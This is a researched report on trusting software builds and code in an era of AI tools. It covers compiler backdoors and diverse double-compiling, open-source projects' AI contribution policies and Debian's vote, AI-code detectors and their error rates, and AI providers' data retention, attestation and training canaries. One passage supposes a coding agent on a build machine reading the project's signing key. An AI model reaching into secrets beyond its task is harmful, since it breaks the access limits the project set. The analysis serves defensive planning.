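His attack works because people usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one. The attacker first changes the compiler so that it adds a backdoor whenever it compiles the login program. Anyone who reads the compiler's source could find this change, so the attacker adds a second one, which makes the compiler recognise its own source and insert both changes when compiling it. The attacker compiles this version once and then restores the original source. The compiled program still inserts both changes into every new version of the compiler, even though the source no longer contains them.

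Rebuilders would not notice an infected compiler if they started with the same one, because they would get the same infected result. Nesbitt (2026), in *Reproducible builds in language package managers*, reports that Andrew Ayer independently verified more than 2,672 builds of the tools for the Go programming language and that every one matched. This is strong evidence against tampering on Google's build machines, but it would not expose an infected compiler that both Google and Ayer had started from.

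David A. Wheeler worked out a reply called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in his 2009 dissertation. It uses a second, unrelated compiler. Let *s* be the source of the suspect compiler, *A* the suspect program and *T* the unrelated compiler. Write c(*s*, *T*) for the result of compiling *s* with *T*. The check assumes that *A* can reproduce itself, so c(*s*, *A*) = *A*. The tester then makes two more programs:

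*X* = c(*s*, *T*)

*Y* = c(*s*, *X*)

*X* will differ from *A* because *T* generates different machine code. But if *T* works correctly, *X* does what the source describes, and so does *A* if nobody has tampered with it. Two compilers that behave the same way must produce the same output from the same source, so *Y* should match *A* bit for bit. If *A* contains Thompson's changes, *X* lacks them because *A* was not used to compile it. *Y* then lacks them too, so it does not match *A*.

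*T* doesn't have to be trustworthy in general, and could even contain a different backdoor, as long as it doesn't make the same changes when it compiles *s*. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, the GNU project's compiler, with Intel's compiler as *T*. The compiler being tested must always give the same output for the same input, and *T* must be able to compile its source. A match shows only that the compiler corresponds to its source, so somebody still has to check that source for backdoors.

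### Can a project prove that no AI tool took part?

A project can make a good case that no AI model ran during the build step. If the build had no network access, it couldn't call a model on a company's servers. If its list of inputs contains no model, it couldn't run one locally either. Somebody has to know what each listed tool does, because a tool could include a small model. An ordinary provenance attestation isn't enough, because SLSA requires only a best-effort list of dependencies.

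Reproducing the build gives a more useful result. Suppose an agent was running on the browser project's build machine, perhaps to repair a failed step. If rebuilders without any AI tool get exactly the same program from the published source and instructions, the agent did not change what users install, unless it had changed the source or instructions. The rebuild doesn't show whether the agent read the signing key, because reading it would leave no trace in the program. To prevent that, the project has to rely on the sandbox and on keeping the key elsewhere.

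None of this evidence identifies who or what wrote the source. A build platform processes code from a model the same way as code from a person. SLSA's Source Track can record which account submitted a change and which accounts approved it, but not how the submitter wrote it. Projects depend mostly on contributors to disclose that.

The same gap exists in the compilers underneath. GCC has the stricter rule of the two main open-source C and C++ compilers. Under its *AI Policy*, the project declines "legally significant" contributions that contain or derive from language model output. Linuxiac's *GCC Adopts Policy Rejecting Significant AI-Generated Code* explains that this includes output a person has rewritten, with exceptions for trivial changes and test cases. The threshold concerns copyright, so a change small enough to be exempt can still introduce a serious flaw.

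GCC adopted the rule in late July 2026 and plans to review it in early 2027, according to It's FOSS's *GCC Compiler Bans AI Code Contribution But Sensibly*. Heise's *AI Slop or better code* reports that before adopting the rule, the project had received some code written partly or entirely with language models, but it does not report how much of that code the maintainers accepted.

LLVM, the project behind the Clang compiler that builds Chrome and Firefox, allows AI tools, but its *Add human-in-the-loop policy for tool-assisted contributions* requires a human author to vouch for the value of each contribution. Under the policy text discussed in Kleckner's *Strengthen our quality standards and connect AI contribution policy to it* (2026), contributors also had to read and review everything a model had written before asking others to look at it. LLVM adopted the policy because a growing number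 of poor contributions were wasting reviewers' time, not to keep AI-written code out of the compiler.

The Linux kernel's developers also allow AI assistance. In an April 2026 message on the GCC mailing list, a developer compared the kernel's rule with a draft rule for GCC. Under the kernel's rule, a model can't give the legal sign-off that every change needs, and contributors mark its help with an "Assisted-by" line.

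A browser project that bans AI-written code can still ship a browser built with a compiler that was written with AI help, on a kernel that was too. The project could pin compiler and kernel versions from before coding models became common, but it would then miss later security fixes, or have to backport them by hand and find out whether each one was written with AI.

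## Can a project know whether submitted code was written by AI?

In most cases, a project knows only what the contributor tells it, because the code often doesn't show whether it came from a person, a model, or a person editing a model's draft. *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (Hora and Robbes, 2026) examined 1,000 of the most popular projects on GitHub and found rules about AI-written code in 118. About 78% of the 118 allow AI-assisted contributions and 22% discourage them. The paper also reports that 51% require disclosure, but the true share is probably somewhat lower, because that figure includes Electron, whose policy only encourages disclosure.

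### Prohibition, disclosure and responsibility

The strictest rules prohibit AI-written code. NetBSD, a free operating system, presumes that such code is "tainted", a label it also applies to code of doubtful ownership. Nobody may commit it without prior written approval from the core team. The ban dates from 2024 and was still in force in October 2026, according to the Russian news report *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Gentoo, a Linux distribution, forbids any content created with the help of AI language tools. Its council approved the rule unanimously, as Górny announced in *AI policy approved* (2024). The council would reconsider the rule for a tool that raised no copyright, ethical or quality concerns.

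The project behind Redox, an operating system written in Rust, immediately closes any submission "clearly labelled as LLM-generated" and bans people who try to get around the rule. OSnews welcomed the policy, but one of its readers pointed out that it mainly stops people from labelling their AI-written code. Contributors can avoid having a patch rejected under the rule by hiding their use of AI, as long as nobody notices.

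QEMU, a program that runs virtual machines, has given the most detailed legal argument for a ban. Its contributors sign the Developer Certificate of Origin, a statement that they have the right to submit the code. In its policy, *Code provenance*, the project could not see how anyone could honestly sign this for a model's output, so it declined any contribution it knew or suspected was made with AI. Contributors could still use AI for research or debugging if they kept its output out of the patch.

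By May 2026, some QEMU developers wanted to relax the ban. Bonzini (2026), in *docs/devel*, proposed allowing AI help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. Contributors would add a line to the commit message saying what they had used AI for. AI would still be banned for core code unless a maintainer agreed beforehand, because other code comes to depend on core code and the project couldn't easily remove it if somebody later found copied material. Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to the exception for core code, arguing that if the aim is to limit how much code the project might have to remove, one maintainer shouldn't be able to waive the limit. He was also uneasy about documentation, which should record what the developers intended. Documentation that a model derives from the code doesn't record that intent, and neither does a test copied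 from the code's behaviour.

Other projects accept AI-written code but require contributors to disclose it. Kicksecure, a security-focused Linux distribution, requires them to mark it clearly. If a reviewer has reason to believe that someone used AI without saying so, the contribution goes to the back of the queue and the reviewer may reject it unread. Intentional and repeated concealment can lead to a ban. Kicksecure based its policy partly on guidance from Qubes OS, an operating system that isolates programs in virtual machines. It quotes the Qubes developers' reason that generating low-quality contributions takes almost no effort, so one person could use up all the project's review time.

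Under the most permissive rules, contributors are responsible for their code but don't have to disclose how they wrote it. In its *Firefox AI Coding Policy*, Mozilla expects contributors to understand every change, be able to explain it and review it themselves before asking anyone else to. According to the policy, a reviewer should be double-checking "the work of a human, not the output of a tool". Firefox contributors don't have to say whether they used an AI tool.

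### What Debian's developers voted for

Debian's developers chose among the three approaches in August 2026 by ranking eight proposals and "None of the above". Debian compares the options in pairs, and an option that beats every other one wins. Debian's *General Resolution* (2026) gives the full count. In the table, the first number in each pair is the number of voters who preferred the option in that row.

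| Option | What it would do | Against "None of the above" | Against option 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Ban through the Social Contract | Prohibit AI-assisted contributions | 144–257 | 115–287 |
| 2. Allow with conditions | Allow AI help and ask for disclosure when it is significant | 267–139 | 148–203 |
| 3. Reject as far as practical | Ask people to avoid AI, and require disclosure if they use it | 176–230 | 127–272 |
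| 4. Accept for Debian-specific work | Allow AI help and ask contributors to mark it | 259–146 | 115–232 |
| 5. Responsible use (the winner) | Allow AI help and encourage disclosure | 281–126 | |
| 6. A cautious approach | Encourage people to avoid AI, with voluntary disclosure | 276–133 | 130–210 |
| 7. Created by humans | Prohibit AI output but allow AI as a research aid | 213–192 | 139–251 |
| 8. Avoid AI for the climate's sake | Encourage people to avoid AI, without a binding rule | 225–176 | 154–244 |

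Option 1 needed a three-to-one majority over "None of the above" because it would have changed the Social Contract, Debian's founding promise to its users. It didn't get even a simple majority. But opposition to AI-written code was stronger than that result suggests, since option 7, a narrower ban, did beat "None of the above". Option 2 came closest to the winning text, losing by 55 votes. It asked for disclosure but also set conditions on licensing and on the AI tool's terms, so its defeat doesn't clearly show what voters thought of disclosure. The pairwise counts show that at least 409 of Debian's 1,045 developers voted.

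The winning text in Debian's vote neither endorses nor prohibits AI tools. Under it, contributors should understand, review and test what a model produces, and take responsibility for its quality and licensing. Anyone planning large automated changes should discuss them first and keep a person accountable for them. Another clause covers keeping confidential material away from outside AI services. Debian takes no position on who, if anyone, owns a model's output. Disclosure is encouraged but voluntary, so according to Help Net Security's *Debian developers rejected an LLM ban and left disclosure voluntary*, a security team member reading a patch has no more information about its origin than a year earlier.

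Even option 1 exempted upstream software, meaning programs that other projects write and Debian distributes. It also exempted upstream patches and security fixes. Gentoo's policy page includes a similar exception for software whose developers use AI. A Linux distribution can hardly avoid such an exception, since the kernel's developers accept AI-assisted code. Most of the code in a distribution is upstream code, so the ban would not have covered most of what Debian's users run.

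### How the Linux kernel's labels failed

For most of 2026, the Linux kernel project required contributors to disclose AI help in an "Assisted-by" line. Sasha Levin had promised to write the rule down but not to enforce it (It's FOSS, *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached*, 2026).

By October, the news site LWN had found labels disclosing AI use on 1,884 of the 18,533 changes (about 10%) in the Linux 7.3 development cycle. Dave Airlie, who maintains the kernel's graphics code, guessed that roughly 90% of contributors use language models. Nobody can work out from these figures how many labels were missing, because Airlie's guess is about people rather than changes, and someone can use a model without having it write the code. Still, LWN thought the real share of AI-assisted changes was much higher than 10%. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit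 AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) gives several reasons for the missing labels: some contributors had never read the rule, others feared a backlash if they admitted using AI, and few maintainers asked.

Some maintainers didn't want the labels at all, and Corbet and Brauner (2026) note in *coding-assistants* that at least one removed them from patches before accepting the code. Others objected that naming the model gave AI companies free advertising. In July, Corbet circulated a patch by Brauner that shortened the line to "Assisted-by: LLM", and the kernel's documentation later used that form.

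Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, defended the labels that summer as already useful for many patches in his area. By October he supported dropping them, according to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules*. Kernel developers agreed to drop them at an annual meeting of about 30 people on 8 October, and by 5 November the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* no longer had a section on labels. The kernel now relies on human responsibility, since a person must still review all AI-generated code and sign for it.

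*Les responsables de maintenance Linux peuvent soumettre du code généré par l'IA* (2026) quotes kernel developer Laurent Pinchart's objection to the change. He argued that a rule sets expectations even if some people cheat, and that the kernel has always had cheats and will go on rejecting their work. He has a point, because the kernel never tested a rule that maintainers enforced. Asking every contributor directly, for instance with a required question on the submission form, would probably have produced more labels, though contributors could still have given false answers.

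### Labelled commits at Tor

Labels can also expose contributors to criticism. In *AI/LLM commits and Tor security*, a thread on the Tor Project's forum, users objected after seeing signs of AI use in the project's code. One quoted three commit labels, which named a Claude model and two GPT models used through GitHub's Copilot. Another wrote that Tor's reliability is fundamental to people living under repression and asked the project not to let language models write its code.

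As of 23 October 2026, *AI/LLM commits and Tor security* contained no reply from the Tor Project. The lack of a reply doesn't show whether the project has a policy on AI, or what that policy is. Kicksecure lists Tor among prominent projects that use AI and links to a commit in Tor's repository, but one commit doesn't show how widely Tor's developers use AI or how they review the results.

The users' concern is reasonable, but the labels alone can't settle it. They show that somebody used a model, but not what the model contributed or how carefully a person checked it. The users could object only because the developers had disclosed their use of AI. If a project responds to such complaints by dropping the labels, or leaves individual developers to deal with the complaints, other contributors have a reason not to disclose theirs.

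### How detectors work and how often they would be wrong

If contributors won't say, a project could try to work it out from the code. One type of detector measures how predictable the code is to a language model. The model reads it one token (roughly a word or symbol) at a time and gives the probability *p* of each token *x* after the ones before it. The detector then averages the logarithms over all *n* tokens:

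score = (1/*n*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁)

Models tend to choose likely tokens, so a high average score suggests that a model wrote the code. But people also write predictable code, because the programming language's grammar, the project's style rules and the surrounding functions leave them few choices. A ten-line fix is also too short for the average to be reliable.

A second type is a classifier, a program trained on code whose origin is known. It learns patterns that distinguish AI-written code from human-written code, such as variable naming and comment style. These patterns change with each new model, and a contributor can remove many of them by asking the model to imitate the project's existing code. One OSnews reader mockingly suggested telling the model to drop the cheerful tone, cut half the tests and add two or three grammar mistakes.

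Watermarks are more reliable in principle. The company that runs the model makes certain choices slightly more likely in its output, creating a pattern that someone with the right key can recognise later. This requires the company's cooperation, and a contributor can avoid the watermark by using a different model or rewriting the output. A short patch also has few choices that can carry the pattern.

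Even a fairly good detector would cause problems for a project. Suppose, with invented figures, that 200 of 1,000 submissions are AI-written, and that the detector catches 80% of those and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. It would miss 40 AI-written submissions and flag 240 submissions in total, of which 80, or one in three, would be flagged wrongly.

Suppose the project bans AI-written code, and the ban deters 150 of the 200 AI-written submissions. The detector is as good as before, but most of the submissions it flags are now human-written. The table also shows a project where most submissions are AI-written.

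| Situation | AI-written | Not AI-written | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Missed | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 200 | 800 | 160 | 80 | 40 | 33% |
| After a ban that deters most AI use | 50 | 800 | 40 | 80 | 10 | 67% |
| Most submissions are AI-written | 800 | 200 | 640 | 20 | 160 | 3% |

The second row is probably too optimistic, since people who ignore a ban are also the most likely to disguise their code. False flags would affect regular contributors most. Someone who writes ten patches without AI has a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of at least one false accusation if the errors are independent. The chance is higher if the detector is more likely to flag that person's style.

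A project that still wants to try a detector can measure the false-flag rate on its own code by running the detector on patches from before 2020, which coding models could not have written. The catch rate is harder to measure because the patches known to be AI-written are mostly ones that people labelled, and those people weren't trying to hide anything. Whatever the results, a flag is a reason to ask the contributor a question, but it isn't enough evidence to reject a patch unread or ban anyone.

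### For and against a ban

The best argument for a ban is that it could discourage AI-written submissions even if the project can't catch violators. The user who started the Tor thread conceded that nobody could fully enforce a ban, but argued that it would greatly reduce the number of contributors who dared to submit AI-written code. Supporters of Debian's option 1 made a similar case, calling their proposal a statement of intent that the community would follow in good faith. This is plausible for a small project whose contributors know each other, but less so for a large one that gets patches from strangers, as the kernel's experience with a much milder rule suggests.

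A ban also simplifies a project's legal position. If a court decided that some model's output copied protected code, a project with a ban could at least show that it had not knowingly accepted any AI-written code. Bonzini notes that projects that accept such code have not had serious legal trouble so far, but that even an unfounded dispute would distract volunteers for a long time. This legal benefit has little to do with security, and copyright is the main reason for the bans at NetBSD, QEMU and GCC.

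Supporters of Debian's option 7 objected that people who use AI save themselves effort but leave reviewers with extra checking. A ban lets a maintainer close an obviously AI-generated patch without explaining everything that's wrong with it. But a rule against careless patches would let the maintainer do the same, and it would also cover careless patches written without AI.

Opponents of bans say that the worst contributors ignore them. When kernel developers discussed the rule in January, Torvalds argued that documentation would never stop low-quality AI patches because the people who send them don't label them. A ban mainly affects careful contributors, who have to stop using a tool they find helpful, lie about using it or leave. The project would also lose some useful work. Michael Tsirkin, a QEMU developer, defended AI help with documentation because it lets people who aren't native English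 speakers write more clearly.

An attacker can lie about using AI, so a security-sensitive project can't treat a ban on AI-written code as a security boundary. A ban may still be sensible for legal reasons or for the sake of the community.

### What a disclosure label establishes about security

A label shows only that the submitter reported using an AI tool. It doesn't identify which lines came from the tool unless the submitter adds that, and it doesn't show whether anyone understood them. A missing label shows even less, since the contributor may have forgotten it, never read the rule or left it out on purpose. Code written without AI can also be malicious. A trusted maintainer added the backdoor in XZ, and a truthful label would not have alerted reviewers to the danger.

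Labels do have some use. Brauner, in *coding-assistants*, describes them as a "careful review" signal for reviewers who want to give AI-written work extra attention. They could also help after a release. If researchers found that a model tended to write the same faulty certificate check, a browser project could search its history for changes made with that model. The kernel's original format would have supported such a search because it named the model and version, but the shorter "Assisted-by: LLM" doesn't. Even with the original format, the search would probably have missed most of the affected code, because only a tenth of the changes were labelled.

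Labels on AI-written code become harmful if reviewers read unlabelled patches less carefully, because an attacker only has to leave the label out. The browser project should therefore decide how closely to review a patch based on what it changes. Changes to the image library, the certificate checks and the build scripts need careful review whether a person or an AI wrote them.

The project can also make rules about the patch itself, which it can check without knowing who wrote it. Bonzini's 20-line limit on small fixes is partly such a rule, since anyone can count the lines. He also proposes asking contributors to confirm that a regression test fails without the fix, which the browser's pipeline could verify automatically. For the malformed image, the pipeline would run the new test on the old code, confirm that it crashes, and run the test again with the volunteer's ten lines. A maintainer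 could then ask the volunteer why the old code crashed. A model can help write that answer too, but the maintainer can check it against the code.

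## What assurance can a project get about code it sends to an AI provider?

A volunteer who uses a coding agent to fix a crash sends the agent's provider much of the code around the crash. In an open-source project, most of that code is already public, but the agent also sends other things it reads while it works, such as a password in a log or details of an unfixed flaw. Once this material is on the provider's servers, the project has to rely largely on the provider's statements about what happens to it.

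### What leaves the developer's machine

Suppose a developer at the browser project asks an agent why a malformed image crashes the browser. The agent's program runs on the developer's machine, but the model runs on the provider's servers and can use only what the program sends. The first request contains the question and the agent's standing instructions. The model's reply calls for the image decoder, so the program sends that file. The next reply calls for a test run, so the program runs the test and sends the output, which may include a crash report, pieces of memory and folder names that contain the developer's name.

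The coding tool usually resends the whole conversation with each request, because the model doesn't retain earlier requests. If a test prints an access token into a log that the tool reads, the provider may receive that token dozens of times. According to Anthropic's *Data usage*, Claude Code encrypts prompts and answers in transit. This protects them from eavesdroppers on the network, but the provider has to decrypt the text to process it.

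GitHub says Copilot can collect not only the text of a question but also the code around the cursor, file names, the structure of the repository and the way the developer moves between files.

Agents also send usage data. Claude Code reports speed, reliability and usage patterns to Anthropic, and errors to another company, Sentry. Anthropic says its usage reports contain no code or file paths, and users can turn off both kinds of report.

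Code sent as feedback is easier to overlook. Claude Code's feedback command sends Anthropic the full conversation, including code, and Anthropic keeps it for five years. The program may also prompt the developer after a session to let Anthropic look at the transcript. If the developer agrees, the program removes keys and tokens in formats it recognises, then uploads the rest unchanged, including any description of an unpublished flaw. Anthropic keeps these transcripts for up to six months.

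Claude Code saves its transcripts unencrypted on the developer's disk for 30 days by default. Organisations that use Anthropic's Compliance API, which gives administrators records of what their staff do, may have much older copies. Anthropic's *API and data retention* gives a default retention period of six years for transcripts from developers' machines. The Compliance API doesn't capture sessions under zero data retention.

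### Who may store the data and train on it

The table compares the standard terms. The last row covers Claude through Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service that offers models from several companies.

| Service and account | Training on prompts and code | Standard storage |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ | Yes, unless the user opts out | No period in GitHub's announcement |
| GitHub Copilot Business and Enterprise | No | Depends on the customer's agreement |
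| Claude Free, Pro and Max | Only if the user's setting allows it | 5 years if it does, 30 days if not |
| Claude Team, Enterprise and API | No, unless the customer opts in | 30 days |
| ChatGPT Free, Plus and Pro | Depends on the user's setting | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| OpenAI API | No, unless the customer opts in | Up to 30 days for abuse monitoring, longer for some functions |
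| Claude through Amazon Bedrock | No, unless the customer opts in | Amazon's policy, with a 30-day minimum by default for Anthropic's strongest models |

A project's assurance depends more on the type of account than on the company. All the business services exclude customers' code from training by default, while with the personal ones it depends on a setting that the project can't see. Assurance is therefore harder for a volunteer project to get, because its contributors mostly use their own accounts.

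An employer can restrict the use of personal AI accounts on its code. Washington State University's *GitHub Copilot Interaction Data Usage Policy* bars people from using personal Copilot plans on the university's code unless they have turned training off and obtained written approval. The browser project could set a similar rule for the few people who handle confidential reports, and pay for their accounts.

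Providers keep most of the 30-day records to look for abuse. OpenAI's *Your data* explains that its monitoring logs can contain prompts, answers and the results of automated checks. OpenAI may keep them longer if the law requires it, or if reasonably necessary to protect its services or other people from harm.

### GitHub's change in April 2026

GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) announced on 25 March that from 24 April, the company would train models on prompts, answers and code snippets from the three personal Copilot plans unless users opted out. Earlier opt-outs remained valid. According to heise online's *Only with opt-out*, the change also did not apply to students and teachers who get the Pro plan for free.

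GitHub says it does not train on private repositories "at rest", meaning the stored files. But if a developer opens a private file with Copilot running, GitHub treats the parts Copilot processes as interaction data and may train on them. The promise therefore gives little protection to an unpublished fix in a private repository once somebody works on it using Copilot on a personal plan. GitHub does exclude repositories that belong to enterprises.

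GitHub may share the data with affiliates, including Microsoft, but not with outside AI companies for their own training. ITPro's *Four things you need to know about GitHub's AI model training policy* adds that GitHub may hire service providers to help with its training.

An opt-out stops only future collection. A volunteer who missed the 30 days' notice and opted out in June would already have contributed about six weeks of work. GitHub's announcement mentions a right to request deletion of personal data but does not explain what happens to a model already trained on that data.

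### What zero data retention leaves out

Under zero data retention, a provider promises not to store prompts and answers after it has served a request. Anthropic and OpenAI offer this only to business customers they approve, so a small volunteer project may not qualify. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that zero data retention never applied to OpenAI's consumer plans.

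The commitment also has exceptions. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* allows the company to keep a session for up to two years if its systems flag a policy violation. Security work seems more likely than most to cause a false alarm, because a maintainer who asks a model to reproduce a crash and work out whether it can be exploited is doing much the same thing as an attacker. Anthropic could therefore keep the session a project most wants deleted. It doesn't publish how often this happens.

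A developer who signs in with a personal account also loses the protection, because Anthropic's undertaking covers sessions under the approved organisation's login. The consumer terms apply instead. Administrators can install a setting that requires the organisation's login.

Some OpenAI functions store data even when zero data retention is on. Uploaded files and saved conversations, for example, stay until the customer deletes them. OpenAI also keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material. After written notice, it can withdraw a customer's zero data retention for a particular model if it considers this necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Its staff may then read content that its classifiers flag.

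The strongest models come with stricter monitoring. Anthropic's *Covered Models* says the company stores text processed by its Mythos and Fable models for at least 30 days by default, on every platform that offers them. *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse becomes visible only across many requests, as when an attacker sends hundreds of variations of a prompt until one works. Anthropic's staff can't read the stored text by default, but a small group of approved reviewers can see flagged content, and a tamper-proof log records each time they do.

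The models that are probably best at finding flaws are also the ones whose provider keeps a record of what they found, which leaves security teams with an uncomfortable choice. Anthropic and OpenAI are both working on ways to avoid it. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that keeps the monitoring data in the customer's cloud storage, under the customer's encryption keys. Until it is ready, eligible customers can use the Fable models with zero data retention. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) previews a similar system called Private Safety Processing. In both systems, automated checks still examine the text, but the provider's staff don't need to.

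### How a court order stopped deletion

A court can also order a provider to keep data it has promised to delete. On 13 May 2025, a judge in the New York Times's copyright lawsuit against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve output logs it would otherwise delete. Willison pointed out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that the order covered temporary chats and the API outputs of paying customers, which OpenAI had previously kept for only 30 days.

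According to OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), the order covered ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team, and the API without zero data retention. It did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise or Edu. API customers with zero data retention were also unaffected, because OpenAI had no stored data of theirs to preserve.

OpenAI's general duty to save new logs ended on 26 September 2025. The US District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) still requires it to keep the logs it had already saved, except for requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. OpenAI must also continue saving new logs from accounts linked to web domains that the newspapers had identified. It describes the remaining data as coming from April to September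 2025. The April logs are presumably ones that the 30-day deletion had not yet removed when the order arrived.

In October 2025, OpenAI said that only a small legal and security team could access this store and that it wasn't then handing the data to anyone. The newspapers obtained other records through the same case. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that in January a district judge upheld an order for a sample of 20 million anonymised logs. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports a March order for 88 million more.

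The court did consider privacy. Data Privacy + Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) lists three safeguards for the 20 million logs: cutting the number from tens of billions, removing identifying details, and a protective order that limits how the parties may use them. If the sample was random, any one conversation had at most about a 1 in 500 chance of being in it (20 million out of at least 10 billion). But removing a developer's name would not disguise a discussion of the browser's image decoder, because the code identifies the project.

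Zero data retention worked well in this case, but it does not protect against every court order. Both providers' terms allow exceptions where the law requires them, and a court could conceivably require a provider to start storing data it had never stored before.

### What a project can check for itself

The table ranks five kinds of assurance, from the weakest to the strongest, by how much the project can verify.

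| Assurance | What the project can check | What it has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| A published promise | The wording, and whether it has changed | The provider follows it and won't change it at a bad moment |
| A contract | The wording and the exceptions | The provider keeps to it, since a breach may never come to light |
| An independent audit | The auditor's report | The auditor looked in the right places, and nothing changed afterwards |
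| Hardware attestation | Which software the server started | The chip maker, the software and everyone with physical access to the server |
| A local model without a network | Whether the machine has a connection | The people who use the machine |

A contract is better than a promise because the customer can sue over a breach, but only after finding out about it. An audit can uncover problems that customers wouldn't see, such as an employee with unnecessary access to logs, but it normally covers only certain systems over a certain period and doesn't show how the provider handled a particular prompt.

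Most volunteer projects can rely only on the provider's published terms. They can at least save a dated copy, so that they can later show what the provider had promised when they sent the code.

### Checking the provider's server

Hardware attestation lets a customer check what a remote server is running before sending it anything. The server's processor sets up a protected virtual machine, encrypts its memory and calculates a hash, called the measurement, of the software loaded at the start. The processor signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer. The customer's program verifies the signature, compares the measurement with the expected value and encrypts the prompt so that only the protected virtual machine can read it. Models usually run on graphics processors, so the customer needs a similar check for those.

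The measurement identifies the software but doesn't show what the software does. A program that saves every prompt to disk can still have a valid attestation. To rule this out, the provider has to publish the program's source and make its build reproducible, and outsiders have to read the source and repeat the build after every update.

In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali of OpenAI argues that encryption and attestation give stronger guarantees than policy alone, and that outsiders can audit them. He lists software updates, incidents and the question of whom to trust among the unsolved problems. The makers of OpenPCC, an open standard for confidential AI services, argue on a Cloud Security Alliance page that a provider can guarantee that nobody can subpoena or steal prompts only if it doesn't store them at all. Their design also hides who sent each request.

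Attacks published in 2025 exposed a weakness in the hardware. In *TEE.fail*, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix put a device between a server's processor and its memory, using equipment that cost less than $1,000. The processor always encrypted the same data at the same address in the same way, so the researchers could recognise repeated values in the encrypted traffic. From these they recovered signing keys, including one from an Intel server that let them forge attestations. *Battering RAM*, published a few weeks earlier, used a device that cost about $50 to break the protection of Intel and AMD processors with an older type of memory.

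Both attacks require physical access to the server, and chip makers generally say their products aren't meant to defend against such attacks. But the provider or its data centre has that access, and the customer wanted protection from them. Attestation is still worth having because it helps protect against mistakes, such as an employee switching on logging, whereas someone would have to fit a device to a memory slot deliberately.

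### Running the model locally

A project can avoid most of these questions by running an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on a computer with no network connection. The developer can make sure the computer is offline by unplugging the network cable and turning off the wireless. Even a malicious model could not send anything out, though its answers could still be wrong or harmful.

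A project that uses an open-weight model gives up some ability. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best models overall. This is a modest loss for routine work such as explaining a crash report. It matters more when searching for vulnerabilities, because an attacker may be using a newer model.

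The best open-weight models also need expensive machines. The memory for a model's parameters is roughly

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter / 8.

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 4 bits each, needs 500 GB of memory. That takes at least seven graphics processors with 80 GB each, before counting the memory for the conversation, and each processor costs tens of thousands of dollars. A model with 30 billion parameters needs only 15 GB and fits on a good consumer graphics card, but it will usually be more than four months behind. Renting a large machine costs less at first, but the project would again be sending its code to a provider.

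### Why a customer can hardly prove that no training took place

Suppose the browser project sends a private design document to a provider and later wonders whether the provider trained a model on it. The project could prepare for this by planting a canary, a random string that appears nowhere else, in the document. When the next model comes out, the project checks whether the model finds the canary more likely than other random strings of the same form. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *The Secret Sharer*, measure this as

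exposure = log₂ |*R*| − log₂ rank,

where |*R*| is the number of possible strings and the rank is the canary's place when all of them are sorted from most to least likely.

With 2²⁰ possible strings (about a million), a canary in first place has an exposure of 20. A model that was not trained on the canary would rank it first about once in a million tries, so a first-place rank would be strong evidence of training, provided the string had not leaked some other way. A canary in 500,000th place has an exposure of about 1, as expected from a model that was not trained on it.

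A canary can show that a provider trained on a document, but that second result doesn't prove that the provider left it out. The model may have seen the string only once and not memorised it, or a filter may have removed the string and kept the rest of the text. The provider may also be saving the document for a later model. The test needs the probabilities that the model assigns to each string, which many commercial services don't reveal.

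To prove that it had not used the document, a provider would have to disclose everything it trained on and show that it had used nothing else. No company is likely to do this, since the data would include trade secrets and other customers' prompts.

For public code, even a positive result is weak evidence that the provider trained on code the project sent, because a model that can reproduce the browser's image decoder could have learned it from the project's own website.

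### Public code, keys and unpublished flaws

A project can object to training on its public code, but it has few ways to prevent it. Codeberg, a community-run site that hosts open-source projects, voted in 2026 on a motion to forbid scraping of project code for use in language models. Hackaday's *Codeberg Bans Cryptocurrency And LLM-Generated Code Projects* reports that the motion "easily passed" but gives no count for it. The count it does give, 358 votes to 144, was for a separate motion, which bars projects whose code comes largely from language models.

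Codeberg's terms now forbid such scraping, but the code is still public, so a company can copy it from Codeberg or a mirror. The ban also can't stop contributors from sending code to an AI provider from their own machines. For the browser project, this is mainly a question of principle, because attackers can already read the code.

Questions about public code can still be sensitive. If a security team member asks an agent ten questions about one length check in the image decoder, anyone who reads the log can guess where the flaw is.

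A project should never send signing keys or tokens to a provider, and no coding task requires it. If a token ends up in a prompt, the project should replace the token immediately instead of relying on the provider to delete it.

An embargoed vulnerability only has to stay secret until the fix is released, but unlike a token, it can't be replaced if it leaks. Suppose a project discusses a flaw with an agent on the day it learns of it, and releases the fix two weeks later. A provider that deletes conversations after 30 days would still have this one when the fix comes out, as would a provider that keeps them for five years, so for this flaw the two policies are equally risky during the embargo. Training is a smaller worry here, because a new model would probably come out after the fix. If a design weakness in an anonymity tool takes a year to repair, both storage and training matter.

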